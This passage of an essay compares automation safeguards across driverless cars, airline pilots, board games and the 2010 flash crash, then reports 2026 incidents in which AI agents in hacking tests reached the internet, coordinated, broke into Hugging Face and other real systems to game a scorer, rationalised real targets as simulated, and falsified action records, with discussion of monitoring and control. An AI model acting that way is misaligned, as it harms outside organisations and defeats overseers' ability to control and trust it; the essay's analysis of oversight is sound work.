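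These are the company's own figures. Quartz (2026) notes that earlier versions of the research were peer-reviewed, but that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The figures also cannot yet show much about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. On the streets where they operate, though, the cars appear to be much safer than human drivers.

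Waymo's driverless ride service is large for a new service but tiny compared with ordinary driving. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the state regulator's count of 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. In 2018 Waymo described a fleet that could make up to a million trips a day in the early 2020s. Its cars now cover about 50 million miles a quarter, or roughly one in every 16,000 miles Americans drive.

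Permits account for some of the gap. California requires one permit to run a driverless car and another to carry paying passengers in it. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. A Cruise car had hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. General Motors stopped paying for the taxi service a year later. The safeguard stopped a replacement of human drivers that was under way, but it did so because the car had failed to detect a person underneath it.

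Cost accounts for more of the gap. A driverless taxi still needs people to clean it, charge it and help it when it gets stuck. When a car cannot interpret a scene, it sends a request to a remote worker, who suggests what to do. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars needed such help 2–4% of the time. At 3%, one worker could in theory look after about 33 cars, if no two cars needed help at once. But the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

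Waymo also adds safeguards that no permit requires. In a new city, it normally drives first with a specialist on board, then without one but only for employees, and finally for the public. In July 2026, Waymo was about to begin the employee-only step in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. This caution slows expansion, but it may also be why the company has kept its permits.

The forecasts of 2015 to 2020 failed because the cars could not drive well enough without help. Since about 2023, the cars' limits have explained less of the delay in the cities where they operate, and permits, money and the work of preparing each new city have explained more. The cars' limits are still the main explanation on much of the rest of the road network. No company has shown a car that can drive without help on all roads and in all weather, as a long-distance lorry driver has to.

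### Airline pilots

An autopilot holds an airliner's course, height and speed for most of a flight. In a survey reported by the *New York Times* in 2015, pilots of the Boeing 777 said they steered by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight. Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, and Airbus has shown a test aircraft taking off by itself. In 2017 analysts at the bank UBS thought pilotless passenger aircraft would be technically possible by about 2025. In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific hoped to have only one pilot on duty during the long middle part of some flights, also from 2025. Airliners still fly with at least two pilots.

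Seven minutes of steering is a poor measure of how much a pilot contributes, because the work left to pilots includes the hardest moments. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which needed them, disconnected. The pilots then lost control of an aircraft that they could have kept flying level, and all 228 people on board died. The accident shows that automation can stop working in unusual conditions, and that two pilots do not always cope when it does.

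The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether airlines could manage with fewer pilots, citing the progress of automation and the needs of the industry. It considered two arrangements, one with a single pilot at the controls only while cruising and one with a single pilot for the whole flight. The first would save money on long flights, which often carry three or four pilots so that each can rest. ECA, an association of European pilots' unions, describes it as a way of stretching the limits on working hours, because one pilot could sleep while the other flew alone.

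In June 2025 EASA published its conclusion that equal safety with one pilot instead of two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits, even during cruise (quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single-pilot operations research*, 2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main dangers: a lone pilot may fall ill, get tired or doze off, and has nobody to catch a mistake.

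These are mostly human weaknesses, and they are a reason to keep more people in the cockpit only because the aircraft cannot take over when the pilot fails. The agency will reconsider the cruise arrangement once someone has built and tested a "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. It would monitor the pilot's health and workload, detect security threats and provide an automatic backup. Small aircraft already have part of this. Since 2020 the electronics company Garmin has sold a certified system that can land some of them if the pilot collapses.

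The finding that equal safety had not been demonstrated does not prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. An outside contractor wrote the project's risk assessment, EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, which carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the agency's. Pilots' unions, which welcomed the outcome, have jobs at stake, and the manufacturers and airlines that wanted a change have money at stake.

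Airlines also have less to gain from removing a pilot than the salary suggests. If a second pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers, flying with one pilot saves $2 an hour per passenger. Many passengers would gladly pay that for a second pilot. Lorry and taxi companies have a much stronger reason to do without a driver, because a single load or fare often has to cover the driver's wage.

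The law requires a second pilot mainly because nobody has shown that an aircraft can do what the second pilot does. This is a capability shortfall, even though the machine does most of the flying. The shortfall may be smaller than the law implies, at least during the cruise.

### Chess and Go

Computers can play board games without a licence, so games show what happens when no rule restricts machines. In the summer of 1997, soon after Deep Blue's win at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, less than two years later.

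Machines can overtake people at once in games, where nobody restrains them, but this doesn't show that rules hold them back elsewhere. A program overtakes the champion by beating the champion, so a game has no further step between ability and success that a rule could block.

Games also lack other causes of delay. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, each game gives an immediate result, and a loss harms nobody. Medicine is slower even when everyone involved wants to go ahead. The Swedish screening trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its main result appeared in January 2026, partly because a cancer that a reader misses may take two years to become detectable, a wait that looser regulation could not have shortened.

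Professional chess players still earn a living almost thirty years after Deep Blue because spectators want to watch people play. Tournament organisers now ban players from consulting a computer, a safeguard they introduced because the programs are too good. The survival of human champions is therefore not evidence of a limit on what the programs can do.

Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) suggests a different lesson from chess, that it takes skill to find where a person's contribution improves a machine's output instead of making it worse. For some years after 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. Programs then improved so much that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. The radiologists in the German study still helped by finding those 20 cancers, but a later program might leave them fewer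 to find.

### When a rule reflects what the machine cannot do

In all three jobs, it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of the machines' limits. If a regulator requires a person because the machine is not good enough, the machine's limits are the reason for the rule, and the rule alone does not fully explain why people kept the job.

One clue is what would persuade the authorities to lift a rule. The European aviation agency has named the equipment it wants to see, and California gives permits to companies that satisfy the state about safety. Both rules are meant to be lifted as machines improve. Medicare's payment rule has no such condition and would exclude even a perfect program, so it can keep a person in the job after the reason for having one has gone.

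Regulators are probably not keeping the second pilot out of habit, since they have let other cockpit jobs go. Early long-distance airliners carried up to five people in the cockpit, including a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Airlines and regulators gave up those three jobs as equipment took over the work. The flight engineer was the last to go, after a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely. Unions had fought that change too.

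Average accuracy doesn't show whether a doctor would catch the cancers a program misses. According to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz expects software to keep making some mistakes that people would not, even where it is more reliable on average. Suppose that out of 100 cancers a program misses 15 and a doctor misses 20. If the doctor misses the same 15 and five more, adding the doctor finds no more cancers. If they have only five misses in common, the two together miss just those five, and a rule requiring both would save lives. Even then, a second reader may also raise more false alarms.

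Places that have relaxed a rule offer some evidence about whether it was needed, but they tend to relax it for the easiest work first. In 2022 the European Union cleared a program called ChestLink to report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. The program reports only on X-rays where it finds nothing wrong and leaves the rest to doctors. If it does well, that will show that the old rule was unnecessary for healthy chests, but it will show very little about whether the rule is needed for other cases.

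A rule can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. For example, airlines cannot build up a record of flights with one pilot while the law requires two. People usually get around this problem by keeping the person and recording what the machine would have done alone. The German researchers ran their program on every woman's scans, including those that radiologists read without seeing its results, and Waymo's specialists sit in cars that drive themselves. An airline could likewise have one pilot fly the plane at cruising altitude while the other only watched, and count how often the other pilot had to step in.

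This works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million flights, an airline would need about three million flights without one. Fatal airliner accidents are already rarer than one in a million flights, so even if a cockpit with one pilot were safe, proving it could take many years.

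## Whether safeguards hold as machines become more capable

A second pilot or a second reader of a scan can catch a machine's mistake only if they have time to act. People often don't have that time on the stock market, because programs can trade many times in a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

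*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the flash crash, written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. At 2:32 p.m., when the market was already down and buyers were scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts' value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

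That rule works if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But fast trading firms bought the first contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. As volume rose, the program sold faster, although real buyers were disappearing. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using people as well as programs.

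At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), they do this when the next trades would set off a cascade of automatic orders, and had done it several times during the financial crisis of 2008. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Because the stop was automatic, it did not depend on an operator reaching the off switch in time, which had been Wiener's worry.

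The halt did not stop the program that had set off the fall. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and it sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes or so, while prices were rising. We also can't be sure that the halt caused the recovery, because buyers might have returned anyway once prices were low enough. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that longer-term buyers eventually stepped in and pushed prices up. The halt may have helped by giving them time.

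It also covered only one market. At about 2:45 a second crisis began in individual shares, and safeguards contributed to it. Many firms' trading programs were built to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at once, the market lost buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so their staff could follow only some of the shares.

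In 20 minutes, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

Regulators then dealt with the faults one at a time. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The SEC banned the placeholder prices that November, and it also introduced limits on how far a share's price can move, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*.

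This is a good example of engineers and regulators learning from a failure, but the machines were easy to stop. When the exchange halted trading, no trading program looked for another way to reach the exchange's computers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. When an agent meets an obstacle, it may look for a way around it, even if its developers put the obstacle there for safety.

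In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the incident the company's models had never found a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks. They began leaving each other messages, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident affected four other services.

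OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer. They expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, but it did not, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

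Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined anyway. A few refused. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July did not know how much this mattered. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible when it asked for login credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

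The outside researchers spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so its claims about which safeguards would have worked rest on the company's word.

### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 test runs, its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic could reach two of the organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the access.

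Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything around them was a simulation. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The models didn't have to break out of the environment to reach real systems, which they at first treated as part of the exercise.

The three models involved behaved differently once they met signs that their targets were real:

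- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but did not stop. It obtained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a harmful piece of software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
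- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though only after breaking in.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers want). That is fair for runs in which a model believed what it had been told. Although Opus 4.7 reasoned in two runs that the real company must be part of the exercise, Anthropic's description is harder to accept for that model because it carried on after recognising the truth.

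Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. From 25 to 28 July, agents in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also acted against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, AISI says the agents' attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no harm.

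Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and that the agents did not break out of its sandboxes. OpenAI had published news of its own incident four days before the tests began, so AISI was not simply unlucky to be the first to try this.

### Missing safeguards and failed ones

These incidents are poor evidence about whether a safeguard would hold if nobody had switched it on. The table separates such cases from those where someone had set the safeguard up wrongly and those where it worked as designed but did not hold.

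| Test | Not applied | Set up wrongly | In place but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protections used for customers; monitoring of the models' reasoning | None reported | A tested sandbox; repairs made in early July |
| Anthropic | Filters and monitoring used for customers | The block on internet access | Safety training, at least in the Opus 4.7 runs |
| AISI | The developers' filters; a block on internet access | None reported | The limits of the assigned task |

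Testers often leave safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. This makes sense if the test environment is secure, since testers need those results to know how strong the safeguards must be. But the sandbox then has to contain the model on its own. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws in other companies' software.

OpenAI says the missing protections would have made a large difference. In later tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack their surroundings when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the system it would have had in July might have done worse.

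Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. Suppose a test uses 20,000 agents and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack. On average, 20 will start one. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, there is still an 18% chance that at least one will start an attack, and with 200,000 agents the chance is 86%. This calculation assumes the agents are independent until the first one acts, which is a simplification. In July, a single agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others joined the attack that grew out of it.

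OpenAI's late response was as much a human failure as a technical one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Chin and colleagues describe control as sensing, deciding and intervening. OpenAI had partly completed the first step by late May but did not complete the other two until late July. It was able to stop the test runs when it intervened, so this was not a loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's strict sense.

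### Training and releases held back

The incidents led companies to hold back some of their work. OpenAI was also concerned that its next model, Astra, might be unusually good at hacking. On 7 August it announced that it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

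On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August.

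OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers with added restrictions.

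Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September OpenAI paused again, saying it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Press accounts differ about the cause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), says that on 20 September an agent in training got around a limit on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links the pause to incidents over the summer.

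OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is one of the clearest cases of a company withholding a finished model from the public because of how it behaved, although the account comes from a newspaper report, not published test results.

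These delays are much shorter than the early forecasters' errors. Simon's chess forecast was off by 30 years, the equivalent of about 780 two-week pauses. No comparable pauses slowed chess programs in the 1960s, and progress had already fallen short of the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, before the pauses began. Safety delays may explain why a product arrives in November instead of October, but so far they explain almost none of the missed forecasts.

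Safeguards could matter more in future, since neither the September pause nor the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came with an end date. But only the pause could delay the development of more capable machines, because GPT-6.1 Astra already exists.

### Commitments that companies can change

All of these pauses were voluntary, in the sense that the companies wrote the rules they were following and could change them. OpenAI slowed Astra because its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to.

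Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Companies are most tempted to skip precautions in a close race, so the promise no longer applies when people would most want it to.

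One argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone and a less careful one overtakes it, the public may be no safer. The stock market had a similar problem in 2010. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, but other exchanges kept going. Some people told investigators that orders had moved to those exchanges, where there were fewer buyers, and that prices had fallen further as a result. Others thought the slowdown had helped. The June 2010 rule avoided the problem by applying to every exchange at once, but a company's own policy cannot bind its competitors.

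Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some training that summer when it had new evidence that its models had harmed outsiders. Companies may therefore be more willing to stop after an incident than their written policies suggest. That offers some reassurance about faults that first appear in a small way, but not about a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

### Repairs and new failures

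People who trust engineers to keep machines under control can point out that the companies found these faults and changed their methods. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop and ask when a task is broken, instead of trying increasingly risky ways to finish it. AISI's quick response and the Anthropic model that stopped by itself also suggest that both people and models can do better.

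Some evidence also supports the opposite reading, that control weakens as ability grows. Agents regained internet access on the day in early July that OpenAI finished rebuilding its system. The company spent weeks strengthening its controls but again failed to keep an agent off the internet, and the September pause followed.

OpenAI compares the July agents to the boat-racing program of 2016. Both pursued a score in a way nobody intended, but the boat could only go round in circles inside its game, while the agents could break into another company. The fault was ten years old and well known to engineers, but it became far more dangerous because the machines were more capable.

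Monitoring also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records the researchers examined, though only on a small scale. The agents altered the record of their actions but made little effort to alter their written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If later models learned to write misleading reasoning, those monitors would become much less useful.

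Speed is another difficulty. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. At their average rate in July, the agents would have exchanged nearly 300 messages and files in that time. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns, which would be closer to what the Chicago exchange had in 2010. But a program that monitors agents has to tell a forbidden attack from the hacking permitted in a test, whereas an exchange can use a simple rule based on price.

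It is too early to say that control is getting worse over time, because companies have also started looking harder for incidents. Anthropic found its April incident only when it searched in July, and there may be older ones that nobody has looked for. Comparisons between models are also inconclusive. Anthropic's newest model behaved best of the three, but it faced a different situation from the others, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, but we can't tell whether it was more prone to them without knowing how many of the 122 runs used it.

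The incidents count strongly against the idea that current machines are too weak to get past any safeguard. As in the example of the inspector, one breach that staff eventually stop is better evidence of this than many years without one. The harm was limited partly because people stopped the agents and partly because the agents' goal was only to pass a test. An agent with a more damaging goal might have done more harm with the same access.

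METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents in depth and assess whether a developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and could last longer than OpenAI's first pause in training.
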